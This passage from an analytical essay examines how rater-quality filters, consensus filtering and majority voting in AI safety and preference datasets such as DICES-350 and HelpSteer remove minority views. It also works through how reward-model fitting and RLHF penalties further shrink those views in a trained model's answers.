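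A rater who always gives the same answer can agree with other raters more often than attentive raters do. Suppose that for every conversation, 60% of raters call it safe and 40% call it unsafe. Someone who presses "safe" every time without reading agrees with 60% of the others. An attentive rater who is in the majority on 60% of the conversations agrees with 52% of the others on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An attentive rater who is always in the minority agrees with only 40%. A filter based on raw agreement would remove this rater first and the inattentive one last.

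How much a rater gains by always clicking the same answer depends on how much the other raters disagree. If the others were unanimous about every conversation, and called some safe and others unsafe, that rater's agreement score would quickly fall below theirs. Raters in DICES-350 disagree often, and just over 60% of the ratings are "safe".

This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than kappa's. Because kappa corrects for chance, a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, so a single rater of this kind should rank near the bottom. But the artificial raters were a group with identical answers. When two constant raters agree, the kappa formula divides zero by zero, and the way a program handles such pairs could raise the whole group in the ranking. This may be why kappa did badly in the artificial test but better on the real DICES-350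 data, where only some of the spam raters were close to constant.

MACE failed on the survey for a different reason. The same answer was the most common one on most of the survey questions, so MACE treated it as correct nearly everywhere. It therefore rated workers who always chose that answer as perfectly competent and gave lower scores to people with actual opinions about their pay.

### Whose safety ratings differ

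These results show that filters remove genuine raters who disagree, but they don't show who those people are. DICES-350 gives some idea, because its creators recruited similar numbers of people from several ethnic groups and recorded each rater's gender and age group.

In one conversation, a person told the chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and it replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 raters the researchers kept, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

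In a panel of only Black and White raters who answered at these rates, most raters would call the conversation unsafe only if more than 41% of the panel were Black. Below that share, an agreement filter would usually count an "unsafe" verdict against the rater who gave it.

Single conversations can mislead, so Homan and colleagues also fitted statistical models to about 100,000 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India. After they allowed for other factors, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made much clear difference, but combinations of the two mattered more. Compared with White raters, South Asian women were more likely to withhold a "safe" verdict, and East Asian women were less likely to call a conversation unsafe. A developer who checked a filter's effects by ethnicity and gender separately could miss both patterns. Age also mattered, but the paper contradicts itself on whether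 older or younger raters were more cautious.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, also find group differences, using a different method. They divide a group's agreement among its own members by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that the group has no distinctive view. Using kappa, the two dissenters in the ten-rater example would have a ratio of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. To rule out chance, they shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and check how often a random group produces a ratio as extreme as the real one. They found systematic disagreement along demographic lines in both DICES-350 and a larger dataset of offensive posts.

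Screening raters with expert gold questions instead of agreement with other raters might change who fails, but it wouldn't necessarily protect minorities. Safety experts also judged the DICES-350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues report that the experts' verdict differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A rater who always agreed with the majority would fail about a third of gold questions based on the experts' verdicts.

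### Which groups lose raters

Aroyo and colleagues do not report removals by group, but their figures for raters recruited and raters kept imply the following counts for DICES-350.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
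| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X or older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The researchers removed men nearly three times as often as women, but removed Black and White raters at similar rates. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between men and women, but with three ways of grouping the raters, one such gap isn't strong evidence. These figures also come from a manual review that considered speed and constant answers as well as disagreement, so they cannot show what MACE or a kappa cut-off would have done.

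*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares each person's labels with the majority label in a dataset where 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

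A cut-off can magnify a gap as small as 0.05. If scores within each group followed a bell curve with the reported spread, a cut-off of 0.15 would remove about 15% of White raters and 21% of Black raters. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the true figures could differ. Scores also varied much more between individuals than between groups, so most of the people removed would be low scorers from every group. The scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from different readings of the texts and how much from carelessness.

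### Who fails attention checks

Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters, all of which use only the labels. They suggest adding other evidence, such as the time a rater spends on the task or the rater's accuracy on clear-cut gold questions. Survey researchers have used such checks for years. The checks don't penalise unusual opinions directly, but the people who fail them still differ from the people who pass.

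Rettig and Blom (2024) measured attention in an online panel recruited to represent the German population. Attention varied with age, gender, education, panel experience and device, and they warn that removing inattentive respondents would probably bias the remaining sample.

Studies of students find a different pattern. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, 55 of 407 participants failed at least one attention check. Students who identified as Black failed more often, but failure was not significantly related to age or gender. Removing everyone who failed hardly changed the internal consistency of the questionnaires, so it brought little benefit by that measure. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* reports that excluded students, most of whom had failed an attention check, were more likely to be Black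 or Middle Eastern than those who stayed. The final sample of 138 included only six Black students. Both samples are small and consist of students, so they are a poor guide to how often professional raters would fail.

Exclusion can also remove people who differ in ways that demographic tables don't record. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 33 people who repeatedly failed simple checks with 919 who met all the study's criteria. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those for anxiety, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Careless answering may explain some of the difference, because careless answers tend to fall near the middle of a scale, which can look like more symptoms than attentive people usually report.

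Some people fail a check because of how it is formatted. YouGov found that removing a line break from a question raised the pass rate among people using small screens. Younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on their phones, so a badly formatted check could remove more of them even if they read just as carefully. Checks also miss many bogus respondents, most of whom pass checks for both speed and attention, according to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*.

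A developer can partly repair the losses from attention checks by recruiting more people from the groups that fail more often. This works if the people who fail hold much the same range of views as the people who pass. It doesn't work for an agreement filter, because the filter would also remove any new recruits who dissented. Suppose a developer filtered a mostly White panel on conversations like the one about lynching, then recruited more Black raters and filtered them the same way until the panel had the intended share. Most of the Black raters on the panel would be people who agreed with the White majority.

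Filtering can also exclude dissenting raters from other projects. Huang and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk clients often accept only workers with very high approval rates. If a client rejects a dissenting rater's work instead of just leaving it out of the data, the rater's approval rate falls and other clients may never see that person's answers.

No published study seems to report how many raters from each demographic group these filters remove from preference data for language models. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) examines how CrowdTruth scores affect agreement within and between groups, but it covers judgments of offensive content, not preferences. A study of preference data would need each rater's individual labels and demographic details, and those details may be unreliable. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 52% of workers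 said that questions about their age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. The count would be much easier for safety ratings. DICES-350 includes the flagged raters and every rater's demographic group, so a researcher could run each filter and see whom it removes.

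## Dropping contested items and taking the majority label

A developer who keeps all ten raters can still remove the two dissenters' judgments from the training data, either by dropping the items on which raters disagree (consensus filtering) or by giving those items the majority label.

Few projects show every item to every rater. Suppose instead that the developer draws raters at random for each contested item from a large pool in which one rater in five holds the minority view, as in the ten-rater example.

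### How often a view held by one rater in five wins

With three raters, the minority's answer wins the vote if at least two of the three hold the minority view:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The minority supplies 20% of the individual labels on contested items, but its answer becomes the recorded label for only 10.4% of those items. Larger panels reduce that share further. The table also shows the result of keeping only unanimous items.

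| Raters per item | Minority answer wins the vote | Contested items dropped by a unanimity rule | Minority answer's share of the contested items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 48% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 87% | under 0.001% |

Developers pay for extra raters to get better labels, but on contested items the extra raters also remove more of the minority view. Using a single rater per item is the cheapest design and preserves that view best. If 20% of raters hold the minority view, it keeps a 20% share of the labels, though the mistakes that a second rater would have corrected also remain. Larger minorities keep more of their share under majority voting. A view held by 45% of raters wins 43% of three-person votes and 38% of nine-person votes.

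The usual justification for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three jurors, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

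These figures are 100% minus those in the table's first column of results, because the calculation is the same. The calculation gives the same result whether the other 20% are mistakes or opinions, but the theorem applies only if they are mistakes, because it assumes that the jurors' question has one correct answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that majority voting in language datasets likewise assumes that a single correct label always exists and that the majority has probably found it. That is reasonable for questions of fact, but nobody is wrong on the contested items in the example, so a larger panel only shows more reliably which view is more common.

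### Keeping only the items on which raters agree

A unanimity rule lets the developer drop disputed items rather than pick a winner by vote, but the remaining items misrepresent the disagreement. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, a panel of three is unanimous on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of contested items. The developer drops the other 48%, and 98.5% of the items kept carry the majority's answer.

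In the 100-question example, the unanimity rule would keep all 70 uncontested questions and about 16 of the 30 contested ones, so contested questions would fall from 30% of the dataset to 18%. A three-person majority vote would choose the minority's answer as the label for about three of the 100 questions, whereas the unanimity rule would do so for roughly one in 360 of the questions it keeps. The filtered data would contain fewer questions about divisive subjects and almost no sign that people disagree about them.

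### HelpSteer's three closest ratings

NVIDIA combines filtering and merging in its public HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three raters first scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters joined. The average of 3.41 raters per sample suggests that this happened for about a fifth of the samples. The team kept only the three ratings in closest agreement. It then dropped a pair if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples.

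Over the whole project, the team and its labelling contractor discarded about half of all ratings, partly by removing raters who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues describe the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, and accept that some disagreement comes from individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

Adding raters can hide disagreement when two views put a response at opposite ends of the scale. Among any five raters, at least three share a view, so the three closest scores are identical. The response passes the final check, and the filtered data show three raters in perfect agreement about a response that divided the panel. The minority's score is kept only if at least three of the five raters hold the minority view, which happens 5.8% of the time.

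The same raters also compared the two responses directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published these comparisons with their own filtering rules. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It had no zero, because the team wanted to discourage raters from sitting on the fence. For each task, the team did the following:

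1. It kept the three most similar ratings.
2. It dropped the task if those three spanned more than two points (10% of tasks).
3. It averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. It dropped the task from training if the result was 0 (22% of the tasks that were left).

Together, these steps removed about 30% of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the task was dropped. In another example, three raters gave −1, −1 and 1. Their average rounds to 0, so the task was dropped even though two of the three preferred the first response.

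In effect, the rules keep a pair only if all the retained raters preferred the same response. Since no rater can give 0, three ratings on both sides of zero can fit within two points only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of such a mixture always rounds to 0. When only three raters judged a pair, the rules therefore require unanimity, which would remove 48% of the contested items in the example.

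With five raters, the same rules can remove the dissenters and keep the item. They reduce ratings of −2, −2, −2, 3 and 3 to three ratings of −2, dropping the two raters who thought the second response was much better. With only three ratings of −2, −2 and 3, they would have dropped the whole item. So whether disagreement removes the whole item or only the dissenting ratings depends partly on how many people rated the pair.

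Not all of the 30% is lost dissent. Two responses may be about equally good, and raters who must choose between them will split even if they don't really disagree. Removing such a pair loses little, but the same rules also remove pairs on which people hold opposite and considered views.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same procedure on a much larger scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions and 40,476 samples after filtering. They removed a sample if even one rater judged that neither response was valid. They released the pairs that averaged 0 but did not train their reward models on them. They excluded samples with wide splits because such splits suggest that a task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. More careful raters would miss less, but they might disagree just as much about a subjective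 task.

### What agreement means after filtering

The steps in HelpSteer2-Preference raised weighted kappa from 0.489 in the raw ratings to 0.843, and then to 0.878 after the zeros were removed. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of reliable data. Some increase was inevitable, as it is when a developer removes the raters who agree least.

A calculation with random ratings shows how large that increase can be. Suppose three raters pick one of the six options by rolling a die. By luck, all three land on the same side of zero a quarter of the time, and only those tasks pass the filter. Ratings within one side have a variance of 2/3, while all the surviving ratings together have a variance of 14/3. Weighted kappa, which here compares squared distances, is then

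$$1 - \frac{2/3}{14/3} = 0.86$$

(If the program counts the step from −1 to 1 as one point instead of two, kappa is 0.77.) So raters who read none of the text could reach a kappa that most researchers would call strong.

The HelpSteer raters agreed far more than chance would predict, as shown by their raw kappa of 0.489 and the roughly 70% of tasks that passed filtering. The kappa after filtering adds very little to this evidence. The figure of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also describes filtered data, and Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of it.

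A stronger defence is that the data produce good reward models. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 led RewardBench, a public test of reward models, in June 2024. But each RewardBench item has one response fixed in advance as the better one, so a model could score well even if it had lost every minority preference.

### Consensus filters in benchmarks

Developers compare reward models on test sets that have often been through similar filters. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos and other outputs. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled each pair according to a written criterion, and could call the two responses equal. The team discarded 23% of its samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific. It discarded a further 15%, about one in five of the pairs with a usable criterion, because the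 raters reached no consensus.

Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural or personal interpretation than a broad instruction to judge helpfulness, so it matters less that the raters are few and similar. This is reasonable, and the raters did agree on most pairs. But even three people with similar training read the same criterion differently on the fifth of pairs that were discarded, and a more varied panel would probably have disagreed on more. The benchmark cannot be used to test how a reward model handles such pairs, because they were all removed.

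Values are a harder case. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages, and sorted the issues into those with a recognised norm ("consensus") and those without ("pluralism"). Two native speakers judged whether each answer was appropriate, and a third settled their differences where possible. If the two judgments could not be reconciled, the team discarded and replaced the item, even on pluralism issues.

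On pluralism issues, the raters judged whether an answer was balanced and sensitive to local culture, and two people on opposite sides of a dispute can agree that an answer is one-sided. But people who disagree about religion or migration often disagree about what a balanced answer should include. Chen and colleagues also checked their raters against items that three language models had unanimously called inappropriate, and accepted a language's labels if its native speakers agreed with the models on more than 95% of these items. Native speakers whose idea of an acceptable answer differed from the models' would have looked like poor raters.

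### Whose answers lose the vote

The calculations above treat the minority as a random fifth of the pool. In 2021, Prabhakaran and colleagues examined whose judgments the majority label fails to reflect in practice. They compared individual raters' labels with the majority label on eight tasks, which covered hate speech, sentiment, and six emotions. For joy, the majority label matched most raters about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 when compared with the majority label. Roughly a third of the sentiment raters also had very low agreement with the majority.

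They had demographic details only for the sentiment raters, and the only significant gap was a small one between White and Black raters. Political moderates matched the majority slightly better (0.42) than conservatives (0.40) or liberals (0.38), but this could be chance. They left out groups with fewer than 50 raters, including the Middle Eastern group, which had two. This was statistically sensible, but the smallest groups are the most likely to be outvoted when they hold a distinctive view.

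Low agreement with the majority can come from small panels as well as from careless work. The sentiment dataset has about four labels per text, so a rater may often be outvoted just because of who else was on the panel.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where the losing votes fall in *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label became the official one. On 919 posts, all three chose different labels. The 2026 study used a training set of 15,383 posts, which is almost exactly 80% of the total without those 919. It therefore appears that both operations were applied to the official data, with three-way splits dropped and two-to-one splits settled by vote.

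Raters split two to one on nearly half of the training posts (48.7%). On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that raters have different thresholds for hate, and that majority voting silences those in the minority.

The 42.6% is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Three labels form three possible pairs, so an even spread would already put a third of the disputes between hateful and offensive. The other 545 disputed posts, a majority, had at least one rater who called the post normal, so the more common dispute was whether anything was wrong with the post at all. The paper's significance test doesn't address the 42.6% either. It shows that the rate of disagreement varies with the official label, from 35.5% of normal posts to 67.9% of offensive ones. (The category counts add up to 1,924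 posts, though the paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892.)

The best evidence that these disputes aren't slips is the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. When one rater chose "hateful" and another chose "offensive" for the same post, more than half of the pairs had highlighted mostly the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Raters who disagreed shared about as many highlighted words as raters who agreed, so probably few of them had skimmed the post. This doesn't show that they held different values, because two people can notice the same insult and interpret the task's definition of hate speech differently.

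Three raters per post are also too few to tell real disagreement from mistakes, as Muhumuza and colleagues admit. If everyone agrees about a post but each rater has a 10% chance of mistakenly choosing the same wrong label, three raters would split two to one 27% of the time. If raters are really divided 80 to 20 and nobody makes a mistake, three raters would split that way 48% of the time. A single split is therefore less than twice as likely under real disagreement as under mistakes, and the dataset has no demographic details that could help tell them apart.

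Muhumuza and colleagues found that soft labels did not noticeably help their classifiers, so they recommend changing how the labels are collected. One of their suggestions is to replace the separate labels for hateful and offensive with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. A scale would record how far apart the raters are, although a developer could easily remove that information afterwards with rules like HelpSteer's.

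### When several answers are acceptable

A single winner can also displace answers that most people would have accepted. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. One prompt was about the use of Malay in a private company, and another was about solidarity with Gaza at work. For each prompt, three participants marked three responses, each from a different language model, as acceptable or not. They could accept all of them or none.

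On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more participants, so keeping only one winner would have discarded a response with majority support. Chua and colleagues attribute this to Malaysians understanding the same question through different frames. For example, when asked when the country became independent, one person may say 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

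The 79% doesn't support that explanation, because generous ratings alone would produce it. Participants marked 625 of the 963 ratings as acceptable, or 64.9%. Suppose each rating were an independent draw with that probability, whatever the prompt and whoever the participant. The left-hand calculation below gives the chance that one response wins at least two of three participants, and the right-hand one gives the chance that at least two of the three responses do:

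$$0.649^2 \times (3 - 2 \times 0.649) = 0.717 \qquad 0.717^2 \times (3 - 2 \times 0.717) = 0.805$$

So about 80% of prompts would have several majority-supported responses even if culture played no part. The conclusion changes little if all three participants must accept a response. Under that rule, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with about 18% expected if ratings were independent, a difference of three or four prompts.

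Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt distorts which response looks most popular. Response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If ties went to the response listed first, as they do in many programs, independent ratings would produce about 56 wins for A, 31 for B and 19 for C. A's lead may therefore come mostly from the order in which the responses were listed.

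These participants often thought that more than one answer was acceptable. Their written reasons suggest that cultural frames sometimes played a part. For example, two participants accepted a response about Malay at work because it explained the tension between national identity and office habits. The paper presents such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common this was. The discarded responses also weren't minority preferences in the sense of the 80/20 example, since each had the support of at least two of its three judges.

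The study does show a weakness in forced choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters who found both responses equally good still had to mark one as at least slightly better. If two such raters chose differently, their labels counted as a disagreement, and the filtering rules could then remove the pair because of it.

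## What the reward model and the trained model do with the remaining labels

Once the developer has removed raters, dropped items and counted votes, the remaining labels go into the reward model. Suppose that many raters compare responses A and B to a contested question, and that 80% choose A and 20% choose B. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best when it gives A an 80% chance of being chosen. The gap between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds:

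$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 = 1.39$$

If a filter removes half of the minority's labels, 80 labels for A remain against 10 for B, and the gap grows to ln 8 = 2.08. If the filter removes all of them, a predicted 100% chance of choosing A would fit the remaining labels best. The formula approaches 100% as the gap grows but never reaches it, so a larger gap always fits slightly better.

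In that case the size of the gap depends on the training procedure, not on the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles such cases by adding a penalty on large scores, whose weight λ the developer chooses. For two responses and no minority labels, λ = 0.01 gives a gap of about 3.9, and λ = 0.001 gives about 5.8.

Few real pairs receive enough labels to show an 80/20 split. The calculation still applies when people disagree about a recurring feature, such as answer length, because the reward model then learns from thousands of similar pairs. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority label, B wins the vote on 10.4% of pairs and the gap is 2.15. This has about the same effect as deleting half of the minority's labels. Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree triples the original gap to 4.16,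 because odds of 4 to 1 become 4³ to 1.

### From a reward gap to a share of the answers

The developer next trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. A model trained to maximise reward with no other constraint would stop giving answers that only a minority prefers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51/49 split, where such a model always gives the answer that 51% prefer.

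In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If training finds the best possible compromise, the probability of each response $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

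Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the response $y$, and $r(y)$ is the response's score. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the scores have a strong effect.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model's odds in favour of A are $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, as in the labels, so B still appears in 20% of answers. With β = 0.1, they become 4¹⁰ to 1, and B appears about once in a million answers.

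| Treatment of the labels | Reward gap | B's share, β = 1 | B's share, β = 0.5 | B's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 1.39 | 20% | 5.9% | 1 in a million |
| Remove half of the minority's | 2.08 | 11% | 1.5% | 1 in a billion |
| Majority vote of three raters | 2.15 | 10.4% | 1.3% | 1 in 2 billion |
| Keep only unanimous pairs, three raters | 4.16 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

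A β of 0.1 is not an extreme choice, and Xiao and colleagues tested it alongside 0.5 and 1. But real training seldom reaches the formula's optimum, partly because developers often stop early, and they may also rescale the scores. The last column therefore shows where training is heading, not what a finished model would do.

Developers have a good reason to choose a small β, because it suppresses raters' mistakes as well as minority preferences. If the 20% who chose B had misread it, a model with β = 1 would reproduce their mistake in a fifth of its answers.

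A developer could try to compensate for filtering with a larger β. If the filter removed half the minority's labels, β = 1.5 would bring B back to exactly 20%. But the developer would need to know how much dissent the filter had removed, and the larger β would affect every other question too. For example, a wrong answer that 2% of raters chose by accident would rise to about 7% of the model's answers. If the filter removed every minority label, no β could recover the minority's preference, because the scores would contain no trace of it.

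Keeping dissent in the data is therefore necessary for the model's answers to reflect it, but not sufficient. A developer could keep every rater and every label, fit the reward model perfectly, and still lose the minority's answer by choosing a small β.

### Preference collapse

The calculation above assumed that the reference model gives both answers equally often. Xiao and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. With β = 1, the trained model's split between two responses is the reward model's split multiplied by the reference model's split, and then rescaled to add up to 100%. If the reference model already gives A nine times as often as B, an accurate 80/20 reward model leaves B with

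$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = 2.7\%$$

When the reference model favors A over B by 99 to 1, B's share is 0.25%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where one response takes practically all of the probability, preference collapse. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better data alone would not prevent it.

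Collapse can also favor the minority. If the reference model had answered B 90% of the time, the trained model would answer B 69% of the time, although only 20% of raters chose it. The bias is towards whatever the reference model already tended to write.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by generating two random responses to each prompt with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was usually far more probable than the other. The reward models' preferences between the same responses were much more even.

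This result is weaker than it looks because it compares the probabilities of particular texts, and many different texts can express the same view. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each word or piece of a word, so long texts are nearly always less probable than short ones. If each piece has a probability of about one in five, a response that is ten pieces longer is about ten million times less likely. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. But a long answer can be worded in a huge number of ways, so the view it expresses could be common even if each wording is rare. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the responses that express each view.

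The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The best balance of reward and variety then gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which reproduces the reward model's split regardless of the reference model. Applied directly, this method made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it chooses between at each step, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. A modified version, which keeps the KL penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, produced readable output.

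The modified version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are the comparisons more favorable to the method, with β = 1 for Llama and β = 0.1 for OPT. The method also changed more than the balance between preferences, as Llama's responses more than doubled in length and a measure of the variety of its output fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

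Preference matching also does not correct for filtering. If the developer has deleted half of the minority's labels, a model that matches the reward model perfectly will give B 11% of the time.

### Counting raters without weighing how much they care

The 80/20 example has only two responses and one kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the general case, in which raters' choices depend on something the reward model isn't given, which they call hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, income or values, or the instructions the rater received.

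Their main result is that Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response from the pool:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over the other responses } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each response as that response actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest score. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

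A Borda count records how many raters prefer a response and not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where the question is whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot spends space on the grant, and that the other 20% gain 10 units. The average effect of mentioning it is

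$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$$

Mentioning the grant is better on average, yet raters chose the response without it in 80% of the labels. The reward model therefore scores that response 1.39 higher, as before. The gap would be 1.39 whether the low-income students gained 1,000 units or a hundredth of a unit.

A better formula can't fix this, because the labels don't contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving extra weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

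Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses by average benefit if raters' departures from the average are random and equally spread for every response, apart from some odd distributions of the noise. So the standard method works well when raters disagree because of occasional mistakes, but badly when a group consistently wants something else.

### How filtering can change the winner

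With three or more responses, a Borda count can favour a minority's first choice. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but everyone prefers B to C, which gives B the best average rank.

| Response | Borda count, all labels | Borda count, half of the minority's labels removed | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
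| A | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 62.5% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 12.5% | 0 |

B ranks first as long as the minority supplies more than a third of the labels. When a filter removes half of the minority's labels, A ranks first instead. The filter therefore changes which response the language model learns to favour, whereas in the two-response example it only increased A's lead.

A majority vote has the same effect for a different reason, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to language model training. If the developer replaces the individual labels with majority labels before fitting, the reward model follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so it comes first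 even if the developer has kept every rater.

The Borda count isn't clearly the fairer rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable responses, and in the example nobody puts B last. Critics usually object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It can also encourage dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 40% and A would win.

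The ranking also depends on which responses are in the pool. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and the survey describes work by Procaccia and colleagues on how these near-duplicates distort the scores. Suppose the filtered pool contained three wordings of C instead of one. B beats all of them, so its count rises to 81%, while A's stays at 75%. B is back in first place, although no rater has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others, which works if the developer has a good measure of resemblance.

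Real reward models also can't score each response independently. They calculate all scores from the same set of parameters, so improving the fit on one comparison can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can even give the higher score to a response that every rater rejected. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. But if a unanimous preference can be overridden by patterns that are more prominent in the data, a small minority's preference surely can be too.

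Social choice theory also offers alternatives to a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains the language model directly on comparisons to produce the mixture of responses that does best against any rival mixture. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result is a mixture of all three. Halpern and colleagues also report that, if each rater gives one anonymous comparison and chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit.

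If 80% of raters prefer response A and 20% prefer response B, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, because A beats any mixture that includes B. The method optimizes for people's preferences on average, which doesn't require giving a dissenting minority its share of the answers.

### Can a reward model tell a divided pair from a unanimous one?

If a reward model scored two responses close together when raters were divided and far apart when they were unanimous, a developer could at least find the contested questions and treat them separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, the study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that supplied the necklace example.

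"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" sorts the causes of disagreement into ten types in four groups: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Annotation errors were involved in only a minority of the disputed pairs.

They then compared the scores that reward models gave to divided and unanimous pairs. Standard Bradley-Terry models did not distinguish between the two, and often scored one response as the clear winner even when the raters had split. Language models acting as judges also tended to pick a winner.

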